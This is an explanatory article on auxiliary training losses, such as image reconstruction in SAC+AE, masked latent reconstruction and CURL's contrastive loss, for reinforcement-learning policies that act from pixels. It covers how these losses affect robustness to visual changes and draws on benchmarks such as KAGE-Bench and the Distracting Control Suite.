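# Auxiliary losses for robust policies learned from pixels

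## Policies learned from pixels and the problem of visual change

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. Some agents work from exact measurements, such as the joint angles of a simulated robot. A pixel policy works from camera images alone, so it has to learn both which features of the image matter and which action suits them. Such policies often fail when the background, lighting or colours differ from those in training, even though the task is the same.

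One common remedy is an auxiliary loss, a second training objective that shapes the part of the network that turns images into features. It may train the network to reconstruct the image from its features or to predict the features of the next image. Experiments have only partly settled whether such losses make a policy robust to visual change, because many tested the policy on images that looked just like the training images.

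### From image to action

A typical pixel agent has three networks. One is the encoder, usually a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image to pick out local patterns. It outputs a short vector of features called the latent state. *V-Simba* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a common input, the last three colour frames at 84 by 84 pixels, or 63,504 numbers. The frames are stacked because a single frame does not show how fast anything moves. The encoder in *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) has four convolutional layers and a final dense layer, and its latent state has 50 numbers.

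The actor takes the latent state and chooses an action. The critic takes the latent state and an action and estimates the future reward, written Q. Both learn from stored steps, each holding an image, the action taken, the reward r and the next image. In its basic form the critic's loss is

L_critic = (Q(z, a) − y)², with y = r + γ Q̄(z′, a′)

Here z and z′ are the latent states of the two images, a′ is the action the actor would choose next, γ is a discount factor just below 1, and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. Temporal-difference learning moves the critic's estimate towards the reward received plus the critic's estimate for the following step. The actor learns to choose actions with a high Q. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which many pixel agents build on, also gives the actor a bonus for keeping its actions varied.

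### Why reward trains the encoder poorly

In Stone and colleagues' SAC agents, the actor and critic share one encoder, which only the critic's loss updates. Early in training, that loss is mostly noise because rewards are small and rare, so the target y consists largely of Q̄, whose weights started out random.

In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect using a fixed set of 15,000 steps collected by a random policy in a simulated cheetah running task. They trained an encoder and critic on these steps until convergence, then trained an actor against the finished critic. The resulting policy reached a return (total reward per episode) of 9.2, below the 10.8 of the best episode in the data. Freezing the encoder at its random starting weights raised the return to 43.6. An agent that used body measurements instead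 of images reached 79.1.

The failing critic also had a very low training error, one tenth that of the best agent in the comparison. It had fitted its own random targets almost perfectly, and its encoder's features had become highly sensitive to tiny changes in the image. Cetin and colleagues attribute the failure to a combination of three conditions: temporal-difference learning as the only loss, an unregularized convolutional encoder, and small, sparse rewards. Adding an auxiliary loss removes the first condition.

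Augmentation, which randomly crops, shifts or recolours training images, works on the encoder instead. With random shifts of a few pixels, the same experiment gave a return of 86.5. This gain is weak evidence of robustness. The camera in these tasks keeps a fixed position relative to the agent, so tolerating shifted images has no obvious use, and in a separate run Cetin and colleagues switched the shifts off after 500,000 steps without harm. They argue that shifting helps by smoothing the gradients that reach the encoder. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies pixel agents to a laboratory instrument, also reports that random shifts significantly helped both algorithms it compared.

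The network design may be part of the problem. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the connection between the convolutional layers and the dense layers that follow them as the main obstacle to larger pixel agents. Kim and colleagues found that the standard encoder trains unstably, with many inactive units and little variety among its features. They added normalisation layers, a penalty on large weights and a different form of critic, kept the augmentation, and used no auxiliary loss. Across 29 tasks, their method matched or beat more complex ones, including TACO, which uses an auxiliary loss. None of these tests included visual change, so the results apply only to learning speed. They suggest that some gains credited to an auxiliary loss came from compensating for a weak network.

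### The combined objective

An agent with an auxiliary loss minimises

L = L_RL + λ L_aux

where L_RL stands for the actor and critic losses and the weight λ sets how much the auxiliary loss counts. The critic's part of L_RL updates the critic and the encoder. The actor's part updates the actor, and in many agents stops there. L_aux updates the encoder too, along with any extra network that the auxiliary task needs, such as a decoder that rebuilds the image. It never touches the actor or the critic directly. Once training is over only the encoder and the actor run, so an auxiliary loss can affect behaviour only through the features it leaves behind. Updating one encoder with both losses is joint training; some methods let the auxiliary loss alone shape the encoder.

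A small experiment in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (2025) shows why the two terms can both be necessary. The images contain zero to eight objects, and the reward takes only two values. A network trained on the reward alone separated the images coarsely. When trained only to predict its own next latent state, the network collapsed, giving nearly the same features for every image. With both losses, its features formed nine clear clusters, one for each number of objects, and a decoder could not recover the objects' shape, colour or position from them.

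*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) notes that there is no theoretical guarantee that an auxiliary task helps the main objective, and that λ needs tuning. The choice of task matters most when the scene contains irrelevant detail. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, where an objective that rewards accurate reconstruction gives the leaves on a roadside tree as much weight as the traffic lights.

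### Visual shift and the induced state policy

A visual shift changes only how the scene looks. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *KAGE-Bench*. The environment has a true state s, which the agent never observes. Taking action a in state s earns reward r(s, a) and leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A renderer O_ξ(o | s) turns the state into an image o, where ξ represents all the visual settings, such as background and lighting. A visual shift changes ξ but not P or r.

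The policy π(a | o) acts on images. Averaging it over all the images that the renderer can produce for a given state yields the induced state policy:

π_ξ(a | s) = ∫ π(a | o) O_ξ(do | s)

This is the probability of each action in each true state when the policy acts on the rendered image. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that running the pixel policy under renderer ξ gives the same distribution of states and actions, and so the same expected return, as running π_ξ directly on the true states. This holds because the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so an image can influence the future only through the action chosen. The theorem covers policies that act on the current image without memory.

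In an invented platform game, the ground ahead is either flat or broken by a gap, each with probability one half at every step, whatever the agent does. Running on flat ground earns 1, jumping at a gap earns 1, and anything else earns 0. The agent has trained only on black backgrounds, but the new renderer draws half of the images with a black background and half with a purple one.

| True state | Chance of a jump, black image | Chance of a jump, purple image | Induced chance of a jump, new renderer |
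|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Gap | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.625 |

In training, the agent acts correctly 95% of the time in both states and earns 0.95 per step on average. Under the new renderer, it runs on flat ground with probability 0.875 and jumps at a gap with probability 0.625, so its average reward falls to 0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.75 per step. An agent that had direct access to the state and acted with the same probabilities would also earn 0.75. The loss of 0.20 comes entirely from the change in behaviour, because the game has not changed.

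Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, add the encoder to this account. The actor depends on the image only through the latent state, so if the encoder gave a black gap and a purple gap the same latent state, the agent would be equally likely to jump at either. Real encoders fall short of this. When the researchers changed only the background of a simple platform game, 87.5% of the movement in the average latent state was along the ten directions in which the features had varied most during training. The features had moved along these directions into regions that training had rarely covered. Adding noise along them during training raised the return under changed visuals by up to 20%, with no auxiliary loss. A policy can therefore be made robust through an encoder that ignores visual changes or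 an actor that tolerates their effect on the latent state.

### What KAGE-Bench measured

KAGE-Bench applies the definition to a two-dimensional platform game in which the agent runs to the right and times its jumps. An episode succeeds if the agent covers nearly the whole course. The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test configurations in six suites, and the two configurations in each pair differ in a single visual parameter. The agent uses PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, and processes one frame at a time with a plain three-layer convolutional encoder. Cherepanov and colleagues trained it ten times per pair, for 25 million steps each, and recorded the best value each run reached at any checkpoint, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

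| What changes | Pairs | Success, training look | Success, changed look | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters (brightness, hue, noise and others) | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% |
| Colour of the platforms | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% |
| Distractors | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% |
| The agent's own look | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% |

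Photometric changes, meaning filters and lighting, did the most damage. Under filters the distance covered fell by only 11.7%, so the agent kept running and failed to finish. A useful comparison is a fixed rule that presses right and jump at every step and ignores the image: it succeeds 59% of the time, more often than the trained agent in five of the six suites after the shift. (Its return is far worse, because every jump costs reward.)

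Results varied widely around the averages. Success for an agent trained on a black background fell from 0.90 to 0.07 on a purple one. After training on red, green and blue backgrounds, it fell only from 0.80 to 0.65 on three new colours, and after training on three background pictures, it did not fall on a fourth. Moving distractors did little harm unless they resembled the agent; seven shapes identical to it cut success from 0.75 to 0.06. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the 34 pairs after a trial run with this PPO agent, and they warn that other agents may produce a different ranking.

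KAGE-Bench offers no usable evidence on auxiliary losses, and its main experiments don't include any. On the hardest pairs, Cherepanov and colleagues also tried CURL, a method with a contrastive loss, which rewards picking the true match for an image out of a set of false ones. CURL never learned the game, and its success rate stayed near 0.01 even with the training visuals. Two other methods that alter the position of the image content also failed, as did PPO with random cropping and resizing. The suspected cause is that these alterations destroy the on-screen distances the agent needs to time a jump. If so, CURL's failure is no evidence for or against the contrastive loss itself. PPO with randomly coloured patches pasted over the training images did learn, and it did better than plain PPO on seven of the eight hardest pairs, though large drops in performance remained.

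### Three test settings and two control suites

Most of the evidence on auxiliary losses comes from other test beds, above all the *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), a set of tasks in which an agent makes a simulated body balance, swing or walk. The tasks share one reward structure, so their scores are comparable, and the maximum return per episode is 1,000. *dm_control* (2020) describes the software behind the suite. Some tasks give reward at every step, and others only for success. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) includes a task of the second kind, in which the agent earns nothing until it catches a ball in a cup.

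In the original suite, training and test images look alike and contain no distractors, the camera and lighting are constant, and every change in the image reflects a change in the task. A high return therefore shows that the agent learned the task from pixels, and how quickly, but it can't show robustness because there were no distractors to ignore. Augmentation has a large effect even in this setting. After 500,000 steps on six tasks, Stone and colleagues measured an average return of 265 for plain SAC and 836 for SAC with random cropping.

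They then built the Distracting Control Suite, which keeps the physics and rewards but adds three kinds of visual variation: background videos, random object colours and a moving camera. Freed and colleagues still used it as a main test in November 2026.

In the unseen visuals setting, the agent trains on one appearance and is tested on others. This is the most direct measure of robustness to surprise, and the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, another variant of the suite, is built around it. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, the best agents of Stone and colleagues lost half their score at 0.6 for colour changes and at 0.2 for camera changes. For backgrounds, blending in less than a tenth of a new image was enough to halve the score. Colour changes did the least harm in these tests, but in KAGE-Bench a hue filter reduced success from 0.86 to 0.01. The results may differ because the hue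 filter rotates every colour in the picture by half the colour wheel, while Stone and colleagues keep each object's new colour within a set distance of the original. The tasks may also matter, since a mistimed jump can make a platform agent fail the whole episode, while a walking agent that missteps loses only some reward.

An agent trained with distractors can learn what to ignore. If the test reuses the same distractors, a good score may partly reflect familiarity with them, so testing on held-out distractors gives stronger evidence that the agent has learned this. As Stone and colleagues increased the number of distractor videos used in training, returns on those videos fell, while returns on held-out videos rose and then levelled off.

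Results in one setting do not carry over to another. With unchanged visuals, QT-Opt, an algorithm that has no actor and searches for the action with the highest Q, scored nearly the same as SAC (820 and 836, both with cropping). When Stone and colleagues trained and tested them with mild versions of all three distractions, each fixed for the length of an episode, QT-Opt fell to 317 and SAC to 182. At the next level of difficulty, where the distractions moved, both scored barely more than an agent whose camera pointed away from the scene.

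## Reconstructing the image with SAC+AE

An autoencoder pairs an encoder with a decoder that learns to rebuild the image from the latent state. The reconstruction loss measures the pixel-by-pixel difference between the rebuilt image and the original. It doesn't require a reward, and it gives the encoder thousands of separate errors per image, whereas the critic's loss gives a single number.

*Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presented SAC+AE, a soft actor-critic agent with an autoencoder attached. It learned control tasks from pixels that plain SAC barely learned. The evidence that it is robust to visual change is much weaker and comes from a single test with coloured balls bouncing in the background.

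### Earlier attempts

The first agents of this kind trained the autoencoder separately from the policy. In 2010, Lange and Riedmiller trained a policy on autoencoder features and recomputed the features of all stored experience each time the autoencoder changed. In 2015, Finn and colleagues pretrained an autoencoder for a real robot and then fitted a linear policy to its features. Separate training is stable, but it gives the encoder no information about the task.

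In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) trained the encoder jointly with the policy. Their agent, UNREAL, has three auxiliary tasks. In pixel control, extra policies learn to change the pixels in each cell of a 20 by 20 grid as much as possible. In reward prediction, the network predicts from three frames whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. The third task further trains the agent's estimate of future reward on recent experience. On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game, UNREAL raised the average score from 54% to 87% of an expert human's.

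None of these tasks involves reconstructing the image. Jaderberg and colleagues tested reconstruction separately on three maze levels, retuning every method for each level. Adding a reconstruction loss sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than using no auxiliary loss. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better, and learning to control the changes worked best. They hypothesize that reconstruction focuses on irrelevant parts of the view because the objects that give reward are rarely visible. Labyrinth has plenty of irrelevant detail, including walls and floors that shimmer and pulse. The agents were scored on their training levels, so the results don't measure performance on new visuals.

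Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016), in *Loss is its own Reward*, reached a similar verdict on six Atari games, calling reconstruction "mostly harmful". They used a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a range of possible features for each image and samples from it. They trained it on 100,000 steps from a random policy, then started a reinforcement learning agent from its encoder. The agent's final score, as a percentage of the score reached from random weights, was 107% on Space Invaders, 99 to 100% on Pong and Seaquest, 82% on Q*bert, 62% on Breakout and 51% on Beam Rider. Pretraining on a mixture of reward prediction and two tasks about how actions change the scene gave between 99% and 111%.

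These figures are for pretraining only. The random policy encounters few of the images a skilled player would, so some of the harm may come from the images rather than the loss. Shelhamer and colleagues tested joint training only on Pong and found that it worked better than pretraining.

### Two causes of instability

Both 2016 agents learned on-policy, meaning that their main reinforcement learning loss used only fresh experience from the current policy. SAC is off-policy, so it reuses steps that older versions of the policy collected. It therefore needs far less experience, but its training is more fragile. Other researchers had tried joint training with a variational autoencoder, then given up and gone back to alternating. Yarats and colleagues investigated why joint training had failed, using six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite with unchanged visuals and running each agent ten times.

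The work on SAC+AE began with alternating training. A variational autoencoder first learned from images collected by a random policy. SAC then trained on its features for N steps while the encoder stayed fixed, after which the autoencoder trained on the newly gathered images and the cycle repeated. Returns rose as N fell. Even at N = 1, where the autoencoder updated after every policy update, the encoder received no reward information, and the agent fell short of one that received exact measurements of the body.

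The next step was to let the actor's and critic's losses update the encoder as well. Training became unstable, and returns dropped below those of the alternating version with N = 1.

The first cause was the random sampling. A variational encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each feature, and the latent state is

z = μ + σε

where ε is fresh random noise. Its loss adds to the reconstruction error a penalty, weighted by β, that pulls every feature towards a standard bell curve. A larger β therefore means noisier features. When Yarats and colleagues lowered β, training became more stable and returns rose. A likely reason is that sampling gives the critic a different input each time it sees the same image, while its training target is itself an estimate that rests on sampled features.

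The second cause was that the actor's gradients updated the encoder. The actor's loss favours a high Q(z, a), the critic's value estimate, and changing the encoder can raise that estimate by changing z. The features of a fallen walker could become more like those of a walking one, raising the estimated value without improving behaviour. Blocking the actor's gradients before they reached the encoder's convolutional layers improved returns considerably.

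Blocking the actor's gradients from the encoder loses little information. SAC derives its policy from the critic's values, so the critic already contains the task information the actor needs, and the critic's loss still trains the encoder.

### The SAC+AE loss

SAC+AE replaces the variational autoencoder with a deterministic one, which gives the same features for the same image every time. Written as a loss to be minimised, its objective is

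L_AE = ‖o − f(g(o))‖² + λ_z ‖z‖² + λ_θ ‖θ‖², with z = g(o)

Here o is the image, g the encoder, f the decoder and θ the decoder's weights. The first term is the squared pixel error. The second keeps the features small, which replaces some of the discipline that the variational penalty had supplied. The third keeps the decoder's weights small. Without it the network could evade the second term by shrinking all the features and enlarging the decoder's weights to compensate. Both penalties are very light, with λ_z = 10⁻⁶ and λ_θ = 10⁻⁷. (The published formula adds the penalties to a log-likelihood, a quantity to be maximised, so its signs do not match.)

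Each round of training works as follows:

1. The agent acts once in the environment and stores the step.
2. The critic's loss updates the critic and the encoder on a batch of 128 stored steps.
3. At every second round, the actor's loss updates the actor and leaves the shared convolutional layers alone.
4. The reconstruction loss updates the encoder and the decoder.
5. At every second round, the slow copy of the critic that supplies the training targets moves a little towards the current critic.

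The third fix, in the last step, concerns the slow copy's own encoder. Yarats and colleagues found that, with the actor's gradients blocked, this encoder had to move toward the current weights faster than the rest of the copy. Each update moves the copy a fraction τ of the way to those weights. The team set τ to 0.01 for the critic's dense layers and 0.05 for the encoder, so the copy closes half of a gap in about 69 updates for the dense layers and about 14 for the encoder.

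The decoder mirrors the encoder's four convolutional layers and is trained to reconstruct the image with 32 brightness levels per colour instead of 256. Changing the number of layers or filters had little effect on the final return.

### Results with unchanged visuals

The gap between SAC agents that learned from pixels and those that learned from exact states motivated SAC+AE. Yarats and colleagues show its results as learning curves. *Mask-based Latent Reconstruction for Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists SAC+AE's scores after 500,000 environment steps, or 500 episodes, which allows a rough comparison.

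| Task | Episodes for plain SAC | SAC from pixels | SAC from states | SAC+AE from pixels, 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 1,000 | 33 | 974 | 847 |
| Cheetah, run | 3,000 | 366 | 836 | 550 |
| Reacher, easy | 2,500 | 121 | 953 | 627 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 2,000 | 593 | 981 | 794 |
| Finger, spin | 1,000 | 645 | 945 | 884 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 2,000 | 758 | 860 | 735 |

With half the experience or less, SAC+AE did better than plain SAC from pixels on five of the six tasks. On the walker, plain SAC failed while SAC+AE mostly succeeded. With longer training, SAC+AE matched PlaNet and SLAC, which are more complex agents that also learn to predict how the scene will develop.

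Image augmentation soon overtook SAC+AE's image reconstruction in learning speed. The baseline of Yu and colleagues, SAC with random crops and brightness changes and no auxiliary loss, averaged 617 over these tasks after 100,000 steps and 856 after 500,000. SAC+AE averaged 396 and 740.

Yarats and colleagues ran three further experiments on the learned features. In the first, they trained SAC+AE and plain SAC on the running cheetah, froze both encoders, and fitted a linear map from each latent state to the cheetah's 8 position and 9 velocity values. The map recovered these values well from SAC+AE's features and much less well from plain SAC's. This makes sense when the background is plain, because the cheetah's pose then accounts for almost everything that changes in the image, and features that can be used to reconstruct the image must include the pose.

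The second experiment tested transfer. Yarats and colleagues took the encoder from an agent that had learned to walk and used it to start new agents on two other tasks, standing and running. These agents learned from the critic's loss alone, without reconstruction, and did much better than agents that started from random weights. Since the three tasks have different rewards but look the same, this shows that the features were useful for a new goal, but not whether they would still work if the appearance changed.

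In the third, the researchers replaced the image as the decoder's target with the true positions and velocities, which contain what the policy needs and nothing else. This helped less than they expected, and on the ball-in-cup task it lowered the return below that of plain SAC. They suggest that the error on so few numbers provides too little signal to train a large convolutional encoder. If they are right, much of the benefit of pixel reconstruction comes from the number of errors it provides, including errors about things the policy does not need.

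### The bouncing-ball test

To test robustness, Yarats and colleagues replaced the static background with coloured balls that bounced off one another and the edges of the frame, to imitate a robotics laboratory in which unrelated objects move about. PlaNet and SLAC did drastically worse in these scenes, while SAC+AE still performed well. The researchers attribute the difference to PlaNet and SLAC having to predict how the scene develops, including the paths of the balls, while SAC+AE only has to reconstruct the current input.

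In this experiment, the balls were present during training, so the agent could learn to ignore them. The experiment did not test visuals unseen in training, such as adding balls after training on a plain background, or replacing the balls with something else. It supports only the conclusion that a reconstruction loss need not ruin learning when the distractors are simple and present from the start.

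It probably mattered that the balls were simple. A position and a colour are enough to describe a ball, so a latent state of 50 numbers may have room for both the balls and the body. A video of traffic or a crowd needs a longer description.

### Why the background can dominate the error

The reconstruction loss gives every pixel equal weight, as in the roadside leaves example from Freed and colleagues. If the ball in the ball-in-cup task covers 20 pixels of an 84 by 84 pixel image, it fills only 0.28% of the image, even though the reward depends entirely on where the ball is.

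If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the ball's 20 pixels differ from the background behind them by 0.5, a decoder that leaves out the ball makes a squared error of 20 × 0.5² = 5. If the background moves and the decoder gets each of its 7,036 pixels wrong by 0.05, a difference that is hard to see, the squared error is 7,036 × 0.05² = 17.6. Reducing the error per background pixel from 0.05 to 0.04 would lower the total by 6.3, while recording the ball would lower it by at most 5. When the latent state has limited room, the encoder can therefore lower the loss more by making the background slightly sharper than by recording the ball.

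When the background is fixed, the decoder can store it in its own weights, so the latent state does not have to encode it. The background error then falls close to zero, and most of the remaining error comes from the missing ball. The same loss can therefore produce useful features in the original control suite but poor ones when the background moves.

*Contrastive World Models* (2026) reports this pattern for Dreamer, an agent that reconstructs images while learning to predict the future. In plain scenes, Dreamer performed as well as two rivals that do not reconstruct pixels, but it made little progress when the background was natural video.

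The critic's loss counteracts the reconstruction loss's bias towards the background by favouring features that help to predict the return, but its effect is weak early in training. A larger weight on the reconstruction loss speeds up feature learning but also strengthens this bias.

### Rebuilding features instead of pixels

One way to fix the reconstruction loss is to change what the network reconstructs. Mask-based latent reconstruction (MLR), by Yu and colleagues, hides parts of the input and trains the network to predict the features of the complete images instead of the missing pixels.

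MLR takes a sequence of 16 consecutive observations and divides it into blocks, each typically 10 by 10 pixels and 8 time steps long. It blanks out half of the blocks at random. The encoder turns each damaged observation into a latent state, and a small transformer, a network that can combine information across the sequence, receives these latent states together with the actions the agent took. From them it predicts the features of the undamaged observations. A momentum encoder, a slowly updated copy of the main encoder, computes the target features. The loss is

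L_MLR = 1 − (1/K) Σ cos(ŷ_i, ȳ_i)

where K is the number of observations, ŷ_i the prediction and ȳ_i the target for observation i. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, so a perfect prediction gives a loss of zero. To do well, the encoder has to infer what lies behind a blank block from the surrounding image, the neighbouring frames and the actions.

Yu and colleagues compared both kinds of target on the six control tasks after 100,000 steps, with unchanged visuals and five runs per task. All three agents used augmentation.

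| Auxiliary loss | Mean return | Median return | Return on cheetah running |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 613.7 | 613.0 | 438 |
| Rebuild the masked pixels | 647.2 | 728.5 | 346 |
| Rebuild the features of the full images | 767.3 | 833.0 | 495 |

Rebuilding pixels raised the average only slightly and made the cheetah slower. Rebuilding features gave a clear gain, which depended partly on the actions, without which the mean fell to 694.2. Increasing the transformer from two layers to eight lowered the mean to 728.3. Yu and colleagues argue that a light decoder leaves more of the work to the encoder, which the policy uses.

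MLR mostly helped the agent learn sooner, and its advantage shrank with more experience. In the main comparison, with ten runs per task, it raised the mean score from 616.8 to 772.8 after 100,000 steps, but only from 856.3 to 896.5 after 500,000.

Predicting features instead of pixels protects against distractors less than it seems to. Yu and colleagues argue that features are a better target because pixels contain distractions, yet they found MLR less effective on tasks where the background or viewpoint changes drastically. The target features come from a copy of the same encoder. If that encoder records the background, the network must predict the background too, because the loss has no term that separates it from what matters for the task.

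Feature targets can also lead to collapse, since L_MLR would be zero if every image had the same features. To prevent this, MLR does not use the loss to update the target side directly. With pixel targets, collapse does not minimize the loss, because a decoder that always receives the same vector can only output the same image.

For this reason, some recent systems add reconstruction as a safeguard. In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) built a robot policy that learns from failed attempts. It predicts the encoded outcome of an action, compares the prediction with what happened, and revises its estimate of hidden properties such as which way a door opens. Here too, an encoder that gives every outcome the same value makes prediction perfect but useless. They therefore added a decoder to reconstruct the observed motion of each point on the door. With this reconstruction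 loss, the robot opened 97% of the doors after five adjustment steps per attempt, against 73% without it. Across 120 outcomes, the encoded values collapsed almost completely without the loss, with a spread of 0.01 compared with 7.9 when it was included.

On five other tasks they left the decoder out. The policy needed information about the outcome to succeed at those tasks, and its own loss was enough to keep the encodings distinct. The experiment shows that reconstruction can help keep information in the features, even when it may not select the right information. It is not evidence about visual change, because the robot used three-dimensional point clouds and learned by imitating correct actions.

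### Rebuilding only what matters

Another fix is to keep reconstructing an image but remove the irrelevant parts from the target. Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) applied this to Dreamer in *Make the Pertinent Salient*. Their Segmentation Dreamer still receives the full image, distractors included, but the decoder has to reconstruct a masked version in which everything except the robot and the objects it handles is black. In the ball-in-cup example, the moving background would then add nothing to the error, and the missing ball would again be a large part of it. The agent needs the masks only during training.

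In the tests, agents trained on six control tasks with driving videos in the background as distractors. Ordinary Dreamer failed on all six. With exact masks from the simulator, Segmentation Dreamer came close to a Dreamer trained without distractors on every task except the running cheetah, and on one cartpole task it did better. A person has to decide which parts of the image are relevant, and the cheetah mask covered the animal's body but left out the ground plate, which may matter for judging contact with the floor.

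Exact masks are rarely available outside a simulator, so Kim and colleagues also used a general image segmentation model that they adapted with a single labelled example per task. Such a model sometimes misses a leg or a whole object, and the decoder then learns to leave it out too. They therefore trained a second decoder to predict the mask, and its predictions were steadier from frame to frame. They ignored the reconstruction error wherever this decoder marked a pixel as relevant and the segmentation model did not. The average return over the six tasks was 674 with this correction and 563 without it. It was 578 when the agent received the masked images as input instead of the full ones, since a segmentation error then hides part of the scene from the policy.

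The benefit was greatest where the reward signal was weak. In a version of the cartpole task with rare rewards, Segmentation Dreamer was the only method tested that learned to swing up the pole with videos playing in the background. It also clearly outperformed the other methods in robot manipulation tasks with small objects, such as pressing the button on a coffee machine. Both results fit the pixel-share argument, because a small object contributes little to an ordinary reconstruction loss and a rare reward cannot make up for it.

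*Segment to Focus* (2026) also uses a mask, in a system that infers actions from video. The system ignores reconstruction errors outside the mask, whereas Kim and colleagues require the decoder to output a black background. The *Segment to Focus* decoder reconstructs the robot sharply and produces a blurred texture everywhere else. Without the mask, it reproduced the distractor video, the camera shake and the robot's random colours almost exactly, so the features must have encoded all of them.

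Masking removes the background from the reconstruction target but leaves the robot's colour and lighting in it, so the encoder is still trained to record both. Masks also require someone to know in advance which objects matter, which Kim and colleagues say may be hard to specify in Atari games, for example. Some methods avoid masks by dividing the latent state into relevant and irrelevant parts. *CF-JEPA* (2026) argues that two of them, Task Informed Abstractions and Denoised MDPs, still reconstruct the whole image and so use capacity on the distractors.

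### Reconstruction error as a measure of novelty

Agents that descend directly from SAC+AE are still in use. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (Yamani, Williams and MacDonald, 2026) uses PixelTD3, which trains one autoencoder jointly with an actor and critic and has a latent state of 200 numbers. An image that the decoder reconstructs badly is probably unlike earlier images, so the paper uses the dissimilarity between an image and its reconstruction as a novelty score. A second score, for surprise, measures how badly the agent predicted its next latent state.

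The sum of the novelty and surprise scores determined how often the agent replayed a stored step, and in one version it was also a bonus reward for exploring. On five control tasks with unchanged visuals, this method improved on random replay in four and was comparable to the best methods on the fifth. Novelty alone worked better than surprise alone on most tasks.

This use depends even more on a plain background. In a plain scene, a poorly reconstructed image usually means that the body is in an unfamiliar position. If video played in the background, the decoder would also reconstruct new scenery poorly, so the agent would replay those steps more often and receive a bonus for them regardless of what its body was doing.

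## Matching two views of an image with CURL

A contrastive loss trains the encoder without a decoder. *CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) added such a loss to SAC, training the network to match two altered copies of the same image. The resulting agent learned most control tasks from pixels faster than earlier agents, including SAC+AE.

CURL also trains its policy on randomly cropped images, and the cropping probably accounts for most of its gain. In the month CURL was released, two other teams reported higher scores with augmentation and no auxiliary loss. Later comparisons of auxiliary losses with augmentation have mostly tested policies on the same visuals used in training, so they measure learning speed much more than robustness.

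### Two crops and two encoders

On the control tasks, each round of CURL training works as follows:

1. The agent draws a batch of 512 stored observations, each a stack of three frames at 100 by 100 pixels.
2. It takes two random crops of 84 by 84 pixels from each observation. All three frames in a crop use the same position, which preserves the motion between them.
3. The encoder turns the first crop into a vector q, the query. A momentum encoder turns the second crop into a vector k, the key.
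4. The contrastive loss updates the encoder so that each query matches its own key better than the other 511 keys in the batch.
5. The momentum encoder moves 5% of the way towards the encoder's current weights.
6. The actor and critic train on cropped images too, and the critic's loss also updates the encoder.

No gradient reaches the momentum encoder, so the keys change slowly and give the queries a steady target. The momentum encoder adds little overhead because SAC already keeps a slow copy of the critic and its encoder. On the cheetah running task, using a momentum encoder worked better than using one encoder for both crops.

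Srinivas and colleagues gave the contrastive and reinforcement learning losses equal weight and did not tune λ on the control tasks, but they reduced the contrastive weight to 0.05 on four of 26 Atari games. They contrasted whole images instead of patches because they expected a more complex contrastive task to make reinforcement learning less stable.

### The InfoNCE loss

CURL scores the match between a query and a key as qᵀWk, where W is a matrix learned along with the encoder. Its contrastive loss, InfoNCE, is

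L = −log [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / Σ_j exp(qᵀWk_j) ]

Here k₊ is the key from the same observation as q, and the sum runs over every key in the batch, including k₊. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the true match. (The formula printed in *CURL* lacks the minus sign, but the code published with it computes the loss as above.)

Suppose the true match scores 2 and the other three candidates score 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 10.39. The true match gets a probability of 7.39 / 10.39 = 0.71, so the loss is −log 0.71 = 0.34. A network that scores all four equally gives each a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39.

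The gradient pushes the true match's score up in proportion to the missing probability, 0.29, and pushes each false score down in proportion to its own probability, 0.096. A false candidate that looks like the true one affects the gradient more. If one of the three also scored 2, the true match's probability would fall to 0.44 and the loss would rise to 0.82. Such near-matches are common in control tasks, where a batch may include several images of a pole hanging at almost the same angle. To tell them apart, the encoder has to record small differences in pose.

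The false candidates also prevent the encoder from collapsing to identical features for every image, because the loss would then stay at the level of random guessing, which is ln 512 ≈ 6.24 for a batch of 512.

### CURL's results

With unchanged visuals, CURL had the highest return of the pixel agents on five of six control tasks after 500,000 environment steps. On most tasks in a wider test of 16, it nearly matched a SAC agent that received exact states, but it fell behind on the harder ones.

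Srinivas and colleagues added the contrastive loss to Efficient Rainbow, a value-learning algorithm tuned for limited experience, and tested it on 26 Atari games. The loss improved the score on 19 of them, but the median score rose only from 16.1% to 17.5%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player.

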